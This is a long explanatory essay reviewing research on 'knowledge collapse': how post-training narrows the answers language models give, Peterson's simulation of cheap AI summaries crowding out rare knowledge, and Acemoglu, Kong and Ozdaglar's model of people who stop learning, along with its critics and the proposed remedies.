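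Post-training made renewable energy much more prominent. Political and social approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power became less prominent, although nuclear power returned in the four models from leading developers. In a smaller test on poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and job retraining became more prominent, while landlord reform and pension reform became less so.

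Peter and colleagues write that renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear after post-training, but their statistical model gives odds, which makes the change sound larger than it is. Suppose a model mentions renewables in 20 of 100 answers before post-training, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. In the large models, the odds were about 45 times as high after post-training. In this example, that would raise the odds to 11.25, or about 92 answers in 100. Between four and five times as many answers would then mention renewables, which is still a big change.

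This narrowing may not be bad. The researchers asked for the best solution in a single sentence, so a model that nearly always names renewable energy could be following the instruction well. A model that has not gone through post-training might name many other things because it is only continuing a text. Peter and colleagues accept that some narrowing is desirable, since post-training also removes inaccurate and toxic material. They worry about many people asking the same question. One person loses little by hearing about renewables, but if nobody hears about changes to the economy, the public may stop considering them. This study didn't test readers either, so it can't show whether a one-sentence answer has that much influence.

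The result helps explain where the narrowness comes from. Training compresses rare statements, and large models may memorise common ones. Post-training then makes some of the remaining ideas much less likely to appear. The Copenhagen team tested only models that had gone through post-training, so it could not separate these causes.

### Getting wider answers from the same model

If post-training hides ideas without erasing them, users might be able to bring them back. Kirsten and colleagues designed their study to test this on models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both newer than any in the Copenhagen study. They counted only valid answers, so mistakes would not count as variety.

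The models' default answers were narrow. In ten attempts at the same request for a well-known chemist, poet or other figure, they named on average between 1.9 and 4 different people. A hundred attempts at naming a physicist, which mostly produced Einstein, covered about 6 percent of Wikipedia's list. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models gave Euclid's every time, though mathematicians have published at least 200. The comparison with Wikipedia's lists is harsh, because the researchers asked for someone well known and the lists include many people who are not. The proof result does not have this problem. A student who only ever sees Euclid's proof misses methods that would be useful elsewhere.

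The models could produce more names than their ordinary answers included. When the researchers excluded the names already given, one model's repertoire was about a hundred times as large as its ordinary answers had suggested. More natural requests also produced new names. Repeatedly asking for a different person over ten turns of conversation produced almost as many as explicit exclusion did, while asking for ten answers at once produced fewer. The answers were still skewed towards famous people and omitted most of each list.

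Technical settings had much less effect. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, barely widened the range of names. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts which tokens can be chosen according to the probability of the most likely one. It reduced near-identical answers, but 61 percent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a reanalysis of the original human ratings of min-p, which found no gain in variety over ordinary sampling. Its failure here is therefore little evidence about other methods.

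The Copenhagen researchers tested five rewordings of the metaphor request on their 15 newer models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to think of what most language models would write and then choose something else. The answers varied considerably more on every measure that used embeddings, and with the strongest rewordings the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas, calculated like Hill-Shannon diversity, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that could not be classified also roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Rewording made the most common idea less dominant, but there is no good evidence that it brought in many new ones.

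Peter and colleagues had each of the four models from leading developers brainstorm 15 ideas, revise the list to make the ideas as different as possible, and only then give its one-sentence answer. The answers became more varied and defaulted to renewable energy less often, but they still hardly mentioned alternative economic systems, and they mentioned clean transport less often than before. ClimateGPT kept more variety than any of the general-purpose models. The researchers take this as a reason to use several specialised models instead of a few general ones, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one specialised model on one subject. Even ClimateGPT favoured some topics and neglected others.

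RAG remains the remedy with the most data behind it. It raised the typical score in the Copenhagen study by about 70 percent and requires no effort from the user. Users have to ask for alternatives themselves, and people who don't know that an answer left something out have little reason to ask. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that companies could add such instructions to the hidden text that accompanies every request. They did not test whether the more varied answers were as good as the usual ones, which a company would want to know first.

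## Peterson's simulation of cheap AI answers crowding out rare knowledge

The Copenhagen team took the term "knowledge collapse" from Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers, who defined it in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). Peterson used a computer simulation to study what happens to a community if AI makes common knowledge cheaper while rare knowledge costs as much as ever. His main results therefore describe an imaginary population. Its members can decide that rare knowledge is worth paying for, and much depends on whether they do. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by contrast, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar focus mainly on people who stop making the effort to learn.

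### Knowledge that exists and knowledge in use

Peterson defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they believe is available and useful. Belief matters because a document in an archive goes unused if everyone thinks it's too much trouble to look up. The narrowing can happen over time or over "technological representations". Peter and colleagues quote the phrase from the 2025 journal version as "technological iterations", which makes it clearer that Peterson means information passing through one AI system after another.

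He also distinguishes between what people could find out and what they think with. A team of biologists with internet access could compile an enormous list of animals. If you asked everyone on earth to name as many animals as they could in a day, the combined list would be much shorter. Peterson calls the shorter list "human working knowledge". On this definition, knowledge could collapse even if no recorded information were lost. He thinks working knowledge is often more relevant because it shapes what people do. Thomas Edison's team tried thousands of materials for the light bulb's filament, and Peterson suggests that if they hadn't thought of bamboo, a practical bulb might have come only later.

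### How the simulation works

Peterson represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. He uses a Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, whose tails are slightly fatter than those of a normal curve. He calls this a metaphor and doesn't claim that truth lies along a line.

The simulation has 25 people and runs for 100 rounds. In each round, a person can pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from the middle of it, or do nothing. The full-price sample is like reading a book, and the AI sample is like reading a two-paragraph summary of it.

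By default, the simulation's AI samples only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average. This excludes about 42 percent of the curve, which is much more than a few eccentric opinions.

The public's picture of the truth is a curve smoothed from the 100 most recent samples. AI samples count as much as full ones because Peterson assumes that the public faces too many claims to check each one. If all 25 people take a sample every round, the picture covers only the last four rounds. That is a very short memory for a society, though Peterson reports that changing the number of samples has a trivial effect.

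He measures how far the public's picture p is from the truth q by the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √∫(√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

The distance is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, a public that saw only the middle 58 percent of the true curve would be at a distance of √(1 − √0.58), or about 0.49.

People earn a reward for moving the public's picture closer to the truth. If a sample reduces the distance from 0.5 to 0.4, its value is 0.1. Peterson multiplies this value by a personal factor, because some people get more out of new knowledge than others. When the public has neglected the tails, a sample from there is worth more than another from the middle.

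Nobody knows in advance what a sample will be worth. People estimate the value of each kind from earlier rounds and adjust the estimate as results come in:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (observed value − old estimate)

The learning rate η is 0.05 by default, so people correct a twentieth of their error each round. The preprint reverses the subtraction, which would push estimates away from the evidence. This is presumably a mistake, since faster learning helps in Peterson's results.

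### One person's choice

Suppose that a full sample costs 10 and an AI sample costs 8, a discount of 20 percent. (All the numbers in this example are invented, except the learning rates.) One person has a personal factor of 3 and estimates the value of a full sample at 5 and that of an AI sample at 4.8. This person expects a net gain of 3 × 5 − 10 = 5 from the full sample and 3 × 4.8 − 8 = 6.4 from the AI sample, and so chooses the AI sample. Without the discount, the expected gain from the AI sample would be only 4.4, and the person would choose the full sample.

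Most of the others choose the AI too, and the middle of the curve gets crowded. Full samples are now worth 6 and AI samples only 2. Anyone who knew this would switch immediately, but people's estimates adjust gradually. If the true values stay at 6 and 2, the person's estimates after three rounds are 5.14 and 4.40, and the full sample finally looks slightly better (5.4 against 5.2). At a discount of 50 percent, switching takes ten rounds. At a 20 percent discount and a learning rate of 0.001, which Peterson uses for people who hardly learn, it takes 131 rounds, longer than the whole simulation.

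In the meantime, every AI sample makes the public's picture a little more lopsided, and the person who took it doesn't compensate anyone for the harm. Economists call this a negative externality, like pollution.

### How much further from the truth

In the main result, Peterson reports that a 20 percent discount on AI content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. The preprint gives the distances after nine generations of ten rounds each. The last column of this table roughly converts these distances into the share of public beliefs that comes from outside the AI's cut-off. The true share is 42 percent.

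| Price of AI content | Distance from the truth | Compared with full price | Share from outside the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 0.09 | 1 | at least 30% |
| 20 percent off | 0.22 | 2.4 times | at least 15% |
| 50 percent off | 0.40 | 4.4 times | at least 2% |

The shares are minimums because other differences between the curves, including sampling error from having only 100 samples, also add to the distance.

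The preprint's own ratios are 2.3 and 3.2. Rounding can explain the difference between 2.4 and 2.3, but not the one between 4.4 and 3.2. The 3.2 may be a misprint for 4.2. The abstract of the journal version, Peterson (2025), repeats only the 2.3. Peterson has released the simulation's replication code.

The simulation's baseline includes AI at the same price as full research, although The Decoder described it as having "no AI option at all". People in the baseline occasionally try AI and find that it isn't worth the price. Peterson judges the society's welfare only by its distance from the truth, so the simulation leaves out any benefit from the lower price, such as time saved by reading summaries.

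### What makes the damage larger or smaller

The distance grows as AI gets cheaper and as people learn more slowly. Fast learning can offset very cheap AI, and a small discount does little harm even when people learn slowly.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the cut-off. At two standard deviations, the AI covers about 95 percent of the curve and Peterson finds a minimal effect. At 0.25 standard deviations, it covers about 21 percent and the effect is large, though a smaller discount reduces it. Giving the true curve fatter tails worsens the effect mainly when the discount is more than 30 percent.

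The loss of knowledge becomes a collapse when it compounds over generations. In the default version, each new generation takes the public's current picture to be the full range of knowledge and does its research within that range. The AI's cut-off then moves inwards to match. If everyone used only the AI, and the truth were a normal curve, the first generation would end up with about 42 percent of the original spread and the second with about 17 percent.

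When Peterson runs the simulation without generations, the tails of the distribution get thinner, but the distribution then stays stable, and he writes that it does not "collapse" in this case. When he includes generations, whether each one lasts 3 rounds or 20 makes little difference.

The alarming part of the result depends on a strong assumption about forgetting. Even simulated people who don't rely on AI draw from the narrowed range, so they can't recover what an earlier generation lost. Real researchers can open a book that nobody has read for 300 years. Peterson cites historical examples of knowledge that stayed lost or neglected, such as the Roman recipe for concrete and the works of Aristarchus of Samos, who argued in the third century BCE that the earth goes round the sun. But texts survived then only if someone copied them by hand.

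His other interpretation of a generation is more plausible today. For example, someone might read an AI summary of an AI-written article based on Wikipedia pages that people edited with AI. Each step could narrow the material, and the whole chain could take days instead of lifetimes. But here, too, a reader can break the chain by going back to an original source.

### The way out

In Peterson's simulation, rare knowledge becomes more valuable when people neglect it. Those who notice this will pay for full samples, and their findings move public knowledge back towards the truth.

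People in the simulation can recognise the value of rare knowledge fairly easily, because they all see what both kinds of sample earned in earlier rounds, and those rewards reflect real progress towards the truth. Nobody has this information in real life. An unusual idea may take decades to prove its worth, and it is hard to tell from a chatbot's answer what has been left out. Peterson warns against "unbounded optimism" about people's ability to recognise the value of rare knowledge.

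*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises a related simulation by Collins and colleagues, in which people can also learn from an AI that follows the population's average. They were studying Rogers' paradox, in which copying is easier than learning for oneself but leaves the population no better off once many people do it. The paradox persisted with AI, but disappeared when people could relearn for themselves after a copied answer failed. Relearning would help less with the problem that worries Peterson. In Peterson's inflation example, "monetary policy" is a reasonable answer, so there would be no failure to prompt people to look for other answers.

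*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who adjust their trust in AI when they hear about their peers' experiences, and who also see peers accept its answers without checking. Hearing about experiences brought people into agreement without making them over-reliant, but seeing others accept AI answers set off a cascade of unchecked use. Well-designed feedback prevented the cascade. The people in Peterson's model respond only to results, so his finding that fast learning protects a community may not hold where people mostly copy each other's habits.

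### Whether AI answers always leave out the rare part

The AI in Peterson's simulation never produces anything from beyond its cut-off, but his experiment with real models suggests a softer limit. He asked four models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, what human well-being depends on according to philosophers, and matched the answers to a list of 2,693 thinkers and schools. Aristotle made up as much as a fifth of the mentions in response to the plainest requests. Asking for "diverse" philosophers did not help, and with GPT-3.5 it reduced the entropy from 4.34 to 2.94, equivalent to a fall in Hill-Shannon diversity from about 77 equally common names to 19.

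When requests named one of 34 regions or cultures, such as China or the Islamic world, the entropy of GPT-3.5's answers rose to 6.67, equivalent to about 790 equally common names. Much of this variety came from the requests, since 34 different questions should produce different answers. Still, the models could supply many of the rarer names to a user who knew which region or culture to ask about. Kirsten and colleagues found something similar when they told newer models not to repeat earlier names.

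The cut-off therefore depends partly on how people ask, and it also varies between models. Wright and colleagues found gains in diversity from newer models and from RAG, and in Peterson's terms both would move the cut-off outwards. Their diversity scores can't be converted into standard deviations, so we can't say whether GPT-5's cut-off is closer to 0.75 standard deviations, where the simulated damage is serious, or to 2, where there is hardly any. But if rare ideas turn up even occasionally, the next generation at least knows that they exist.

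The simulation's full-price samples are also unrealistically good. Library users usually start with the well-known books. If ordinary research also misses much of the tails, replacing it with AI loses less than the simulation implies.

In Peterson's simulation, an AI sample can be cheaper than a human one but not better. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) assumes instead that relying on AI improves what people learn on average while making them more alike. If that is right, a community could lose variety and still understand more. Peterson's simulation can't be used to weigh that loss against that gain, and it doesn't model an AI that discovers something new.

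### Whether the discount stays the same

Each run of Peterson's simulation gives AI a fixed discount relative to full research, and the discount is the same for everyone. A 20 percent discount is probably too small for many real choices. Reading a two-minute summary instead of a ten-hour book saves more than 99 percent of the time. But a book contains many more ideas than a summary, so the discount per idea is smaller, and nobody knows what it is.

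The discount on AI answers may also be growing, as Peter and colleagues note that AI-mediated knowledge is becoming easier to access compared with alternatives such as libraries. But AI can also make full research cheaper by finding or translating obscure sources. In the worked example, halving both prices to 5 and 4 keeps the discount at 20 percent but reduces the saving from 2 to 1, and the person switches to full samples after one round instead of three. Changes in the price of original research therefore matter as much as changes in the price of AI.

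### What Peterson recommends

Peterson calls for safeguards against complete reliance on AI rather than a ban. He suggests that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, someone should read the book itself and report what the summary distorted. He also advises against building AI systems that rely on one another's output. Avoiding this requires distinguishing human text from AI text and keeping the original sources accessible. Well-designed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) could help.

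Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and Peterson suspects that people prefer a single simple answer to a survey of several views. He suggests that developers account for this preference and seek out texts from languages and communities that are poorly represented in the training data. He also suggests that teachers teach students to ask how representative an AI answer is, as well as whether it's true.

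Peterson also thinks that governments may need to pay for rare knowledge, much as they already support academic and artistic work that the market would underfund. He thinks society should watch how AI affects the income of journalists who produce new information. In the worked example, a subsidy of 2 on every full sample would cancel the discount, and the person would choose full samples from the start. Subsidising everyone's research would be expensive, and paying a few dedicated readers would cost much less. However, Peterson leaves subsidies for a future version of the simulation and does not work out how many such readers a society needs.

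## Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model of people who stop learning

In Peterson's simulation, rare knowledge becomes more valuable when people neglect it, which gives them a reason to look for it again. By contrast, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a paper from February 2026, Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe a community whose members gain less from learning as its knowledge shrinks. Their AI also gives each person good advice about their own situation, instead of giving everyone the same narrow answer. This becomes a problem when the advice is so good that people stop working things out for themselves.

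Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar use "knowledge collapse" to mean an extreme outcome in which a community's shared knowledge dwindles to nothing. Acemoglu won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for other work, and the paper spread quickly. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, complain that people on social media presented it as a mathematical guarantee that AI will destroy human knowledge. The paper proves only that collapse follows from certain assumptions, and its authors call their analysis "purely theoretical".

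### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

General knowledge is what a whole community can use, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's tolerance for risk. The two are complements, meaning that each is worth more when you have more of the other. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless on its own, while general knowledge may have some value. For example, a doctor who understands a disease may manage some rudimentary treatment without examining the patient, but can't treat a disease she doesn't understand, even if she knows the patient's symptoms.

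People usually acquire both at once. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits privately from a working system. The engineer also learns something that would help other programmers, but gains little from writing it up for them. In the model, the community depends on the sum of everyone's contributions to general knowledge, but each person's contribution is so small that people ignore it when deciding how hard to work.

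The AI in the model is "agentic", which here means it tailors recommendations to a person's circumstances or acts on their behalf. It therefore replaces the part of learning that people do for their own benefit. In the main version of the model, it adds nothing to general knowledge.

### How much effort people make

Each person has to estimate two quantities, one that is the same for everybody (the general part) and one that concerns only their own case. An estimate succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth. Precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, measures how much a person knows. With precision x, the chance of success is

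P(x) = 2Φ(√x) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68 percent chance and a precision of 4 gives 95 percent.

Call the precision of general knowledge X and the precision of a person's knowledge about their own case Y. Everyone in the community shares the same X, but Y depends on what each person does:

Y = s + λe + A

Here s is what people know about their own case without trying, e is their effort, λ is how much they learn per unit of effort, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. A person's payoff is

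(1 − b)P(X) + bP(X)P(Y) − e^α/α

The first term is the value of general knowledge alone. The second is the extra value of getting both estimates right, with b measuring how much depends on the combination. The third is the cost of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, determines how steeply this cost rises. People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

b × P(X) × λ × P′(s + λe + A) = e^(α − 1)

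P′ is the slope of P, or how much a little more precision improves the chance of success. It shrinks as precision rises, so better AI advice reduces the reward for effort. P(X) also multiplies the reward, so a community with less general knowledge gives its members less reason to learn. The equation leaves out the benefit of a person's effort to other people.

### How general knowledge grows and decays

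The people in the model live for one period and leave their general knowledge to the next generation, which inherits

1/X(next) = 1/(X + μNe) + D

The term μNe is what the current generation adds. N is the number of people who pool what they learn, and μ is how much each unit of effort contributes. D represents change in the world, such as new diseases and financial products, which makes old knowledge less useful. If X is 2, D is 0.25 and nobody learns anything, the next generation inherits 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33.

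A steady state is a level of knowledge that reproduces itself from one generation to the next. Zero is always a steady state, because people without any general knowledge gain nothing from learning about their own case. The important question is whether a community that still knows a little will recover or slide to zero.

That depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people change their effort when the reward for it changes by 1 percent. In this model it equals 1/(α − 1), and the critical value is 4. Suppose that general knowledge is already scarce and then halves. The loss per period is roughly DX², so maintaining the smaller stock takes only a quarter as much effort. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to √X, so it falls to 71 percent of what it was. With an elasticity of 4, effort falls to 0.71⁴, or about a quarter, of what it was, which is just enough to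 maintain the smaller stock. With a higher elasticity, effort falls further and knowledge keeps shrinking.

When the elasticity is below 4, a community's knowledge recovers from any level above zero, although more accurate AI lowers the level at which it settles. When the elasticity is above 4, there can be a high steady state with a tipping point below it. Knowledge that starts above the tipping point moves to the high steady state, and knowledge that starts below it falls to zero. As AI gets more accurate, the high steady state falls and the tipping point rises until they meet and vanish. If AI becomes more accurate than that, every community's knowledge ends up at zero.

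An elasticity of 4 is high, meaning that a 10 percent cut in the reward for learning would reduce effort by about 34 percent. Economists often assume that costs rise with the square of effort, which would give an elasticity of only 1. The critical elasticity of 4 depends on the model's bell curves and the way it scores estimates, so it isn't a constant of human behaviour. In an extension, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar let public contributions fall less steeply than effort. If halving effort cuts the public contribution by only 29 percent, the critical elasticity rises to 8.

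### A worked example

The paper gives no real-world estimates, and the values in this example are invented to make collapse possible: b = 1, s = 1, λ = 5, μN = 100, D = 0.25 and α = 1.1, which makes the elasticity 10. Since b is 1, the payoff is the chance of getting both estimates right minus the cost of effort.

| AI accuracy (A) | Effort | General knowledge, high steady state | Tipping point | Long-run payoff |
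|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.077 | 2.90 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 2.54 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.011 | 1.61 | 1.04 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0 | none | none | 0 |

Without AI, each generation inherits 2.90 units of general knowledge and adds about 7.7, and changes in the world then bring the total back down to 2.90. When AI accuracy rises past the collapse threshold of about 0.41, the level at which general knowledge settles drops from about 1.3 to zero.

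Suppose an AI with an accuracy of 0.5 arrives in a community with 2.90 units of general knowledge. People immediately cut their effort from 0.077 to about 0.015. The first generation is better off, with a payoff of 0.71 instead of 0.64, because it has both the AI's advice and everything its predecessors learned. The second generation inherits only 2.10 units, but its payoff of 0.67 is still higher than before AI. The third gets 0.63, slightly less than if AI had never arrived, and the eleventh gets 0.46.

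The collapse is sudden only in that a small increase in the AI's accuracy can completely change where the community ends up. Reaching that outcome takes many generations, and the first people to use the AI have good reason to be pleased with it.

An accuracy of 0.5 is also modest. It gives someone who makes no effort a 78 percent chance of judging their own case correctly, up from 68 percent. Collapse happens at such a low accuracy because of the invented numbers, and other values would put the threshold much higher.

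### Why better AI can leave people worse off

As advice becomes more accurate, the example's long-run payoff rises from 0.64 to 0.65 and then falls. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that under a mild condition there is a single best level of accuracy (it can be zero), beyond which people are worse off in the long run. Each improvement in advice directly helps people less than the last, because they already know most of what they need about their own case. Each further loss of general knowledge does more harm, because the community has less of it left. The MIT Stone Center calls the best level a "sweet spot".

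In the example, even at the AI accuracy that benefits people most, 0.2, the gain comes entirely from saved effort. Their chance of getting both estimates right is 68 percent, slightly below the 69 percent without AI.

The payoff also rises and then falls when effort isn't very elastic. Without the trap, general knowledge declines smoothly as accuracy increases, but the payoff still approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit. This odd result follows from the assumption that the AI knows everything about your case and supplies none of the general knowledge you need to use its advice. But a patient can take the right pill on a chatbot's advice without understanding pharmacology. The assumption is more realistic for a doctor or an engineer who has to judge whether a recommendation makes sense.

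In the long run, the AI has to learn which pills work from people who have found out. Kallel and El Louadi include this dependence in their account of the model. They say the AI's recommendations get worse as general knowledge erodes. In the original equations, however, the AI stays just as accurate, and its advice becomes useless because people no longer know enough to apply it.

According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Baumann and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result about welfare with a different model. In it, people choose between making an effort and using an AI whose benefit declines as more people use it, and welfare can fall below its level before AI.

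### A moratorium, a cap and better pooling

In the model, a regulator can add random errors to AI's recommendations if AI is accurate enough to do harm. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar work out the best such policy for a community with a tipping point. The regulator first suppresses AI advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves and general knowledge recovers. It then allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the best level, unless AI is already less accurate than that.

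In the worked example, a temporary moratorium makes the difference only for a community whose general knowledge is between 0.17 and 0.37. The upper figure is the tipping point at the best accuracy, which is about 0.2, and a community above it can go straight to the cap. The lower figure is the tipping point without AI, so even a permanent ban wouldn't save a community below it.

People who live through a moratorium lose useful advice for the benefit of later generations. The paper compares policies by their average payoff over an infinite future, so losses during a moratorium of any finite length don't count. The cap would also hurt the first generation, reducing its payoff from 0.71 to 0.67 in the example. In medicine, it would mean knowingly giving patients worse advice than the technology allows.

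Kallel and El Louadi doubt that any government could enforce such a cap. Developers have no incentive to make their products worse, and a country that restrained its companies would fall behind others. An international agreement would need a definition of accuracy, which has many dimensions, and a way to check compliance across borders. They accept that rules for particular sectors are more realistic, since several professions already regulate how their members give advice. This is a strong objection to the policy, but it isn't evidence against the danger itself.

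The other remedy in the paper is to help people share what they learn, which corresponds to a larger N. The MIT Stone Center's examples are public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search. Pooling raises general knowledge directly and gives people more reason to learn, and the paper proves that it always increases long-run welfare. In the worked example, doubling N raises the collapse threshold from 0.41 to about 0.51. General knowledge would then survive the AI whose accuracy is 0.5 and settle at about 1.8.

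But the returns diminish quickly. For large communities, the threshold grows only with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of N adds the same small amount. Pooling is also free in the model, whereas real forums and repositories need money, moderators and people willing to contribute. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer argues that markets won't pay enough for this, because companies can sell predictions about individuals, but checking, replicating and publicly discussing knowledge brings in much less. He wants universities, public agencies and civic groups to look after shared knowledge, and expects resistance from the United States because its economy profits from controlling information. Kallel and El Louadi are more optimistic, since any country can build such institutions without waiting for the others.

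AI could do some of the pooling itself. In an extension of the model, pooling improves exponentially as AI gets more accurate. General knowledge still disappears at very high accuracy if this exponential rate is less than half the elasticity of effort. The way AI pools knowledge may also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

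### How strongly effort responds

Kallel and El Louadi consider the elasticity of effort the most important unknown. Nobody has measured it for learning, and the paper doesn't try to. They expect it to vary a lot between fields. In their view, licences, reputations and legal liability will keep doctors, lawyers and engineers from abandoning their training when a machine answers well, but people who learn something only because they need it once might stop immediately. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar agree about the professions and use medical training as their own example of a rule that keeps effort from falling too far. The two papers therefore differ less than the criticism suggests, and both imply that collapse is more likely in some fields than in others.

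Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring the response by studying organisations that introduce AI assistants at different times. Researchers would track contributions to shared knowledge, such as documentation and entries in open repositories, and separate people who contribute less from those who stop altogether. Questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter after ChatGPT's release, which fits the model, but the same discussions may have moved to places researchers can't see.

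Such a study still wouldn't show directly whether the elasticity is above 4. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to the accuracy of AI, while the threshold of 4 in the original paper applies to the response of effort to its reward. An AI might halve someone's effort because that person is very sensitive to rewards, or because the AI has removed nearly all the reward. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that their design would measure a change in visible contributions, not the underlying parameter.

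They also list observations that would count against the model, such as people using the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and share the results. Studies of customer support and professional writing have found that AI makes people more productive, but didn't measure what happened to shared knowledge.

### New skills and old alarms

Kallel and El Louadi's other objections concern what the model leaves out. Because the model has two fixed kinds of knowledge, it can represent the loss of old skills but not the appearance of new ones. AI may replace the recall of facts and routine procedures while people get better at framing problems and judging a machine's output. This criticism is fair, since the model reduces everything a community knows to a single number. It is less clear that the new skills would make up for the loss, and Kallel and El Louadi leave this open. Someone checking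 an AI's diagnosis, for example, needs to know a good deal of medicine, which is the general knowledge the model predicts will erode.

They also point out that people have feared nearly every new technology for handling knowledge. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and critics later had similar worries about printing and the internet. Those predictions failed, so we should be slower to believe the next one. Kallel and El Louadi see a difference, because earlier tools stored or transmitted the results of reasoning, whereas AI can do some of the reasoning. Socrates was worried about the individual reader's memory, but books also made knowledge much easier to share, so in this model they increased N. A private conversation with a chatbot, by contrast, leaves nothing for others to read.

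### People who keep knowledge alive

Everyone in the model is the same age and wants the same things. Hollis Robbins objects to this in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a reply to the paper. Robbins draws on research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who argue that women past childbearing age have played a central part in human evolution by providing for younger relatives. These women made up roughly a third of adult women in every population the researchers studied. Robbins argues that communities also have intellectual grandmothers, experienced people whose main purpose is to look after knowledge and pass it on. AI advice doesn't discourage them because they weren't working for the private benefit that it replaces.

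Adding such people to the model would put a constant inflow of general knowledge into the equation:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + μNe + c) + D

With any c above zero, knowledge can no longer fall to zero. Robbins notes that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar had already proved this for a constant inflow from AI. In the worked example with an accuracy of 0.5, setting c to 1, only 13 percent of what people contributed before AI, would hold general knowledge at about 1.95.

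This is a convincing argument against total collapse, since it's hard to believe that everybody would stop teaching and writing textbooks. Knowledge could still decline a lot, because 1.95 is a third below the level without AI. The inflow may also shrink over time. Today's experts learned their trade as beginners by doing work that AI can now do, and a generation that skips this stage will later have fewer experts. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite work by Enrique Ide on how automating entry-level tasks can interrupt the passing on of skills. Robbins's proposal to create paid positions for senior practitioners in medicine, law, engineering and education might help. They would check AI output and turn the mistakes they find into better standards and training material.

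### Whether AI adds to general knowledge

Kallel and El Louadi's remaining objection is to the model's assumption that AI reuses what people have found out but contributes nothing to it, which they call its "most empirically vulnerable" assumption. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, whose results any biologist can use. AI can also help people publish more of what they learn, for example by turning a difficult medical case into a report, so less effort could produce as much shared knowledge as before.

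The original paper drops this assumption in an extension. AI's discoveries are the constant c in the equation above, and general knowledge then stays above zero but still falls as AI advice gets more accurate. The MIT Stone Center concludes that public knowledge will erode unless AI's own contribution is very strong. That conclusion depends on treating c as fixed. Kallel and El Louadi let AI's contribution grow with its accuracy, and general knowledge can then rise. Both sides accept that AI discovers things but disagree about how much it discovers compared with the human learning it displaces. In the worked example with an accuracy of 0.5, AI would have to supply about 80 percent of what people contributed before to keep general knowledge at 2.90.

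In mathematics, AI may already have passed that mark, at least for famous problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that dozens of open problems have been solved within a few months, which has no precedent in the history of science. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models. AIs found some of the solutions, and people working closely with AI found others. A model in which AI adds nothing to general knowledge is plainly wrong about mathematics.

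Mathematics also differs from the model in how knowledge ages. As djbinder points out, a proven theorem stays proven, so D is close to zero. If D is zero, general knowledge can't shrink even if everyone stops learning, but the number of people who understand the theorems can still decline. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find new uses for the ideas in 372 papers that OpenAI released in October, if they come to understand them. Aaronson gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field. A proof that only AI systems can follow might lead to further proofs, but it wouldn't help people make sense of the advice they receive, as general knowledge does in the model.

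How far the mathematical results apply to other fields depends on how easily others can check a discovery. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar had named formal proof checking, games and the search for algorithms as areas where AI can produce something new because a computer can verify the result. They expect less from AI where checking is slow or expensive. A new medical treatment, for example, needs trials with patients, and someone has to notice when it stops working.

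## Evidence that chatbots narrow what their users think and write

In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, people know less over time because they choose to learn less. Chatbot users could also come to think alike while making as much effort as before, if they all absorb and repeat similar answers. Researchers have looked for this effect in records of real chats and in experiments that gave a chatbot to only some participants.

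### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn the reinforced beliefs again. It defines lock-in as a state in which one set of ideas has become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or vanish. The paper attributes lock-in to double counting, in which users treat a chatbot's agreement as independent support for their beliefs, although its answer may come from people like them.

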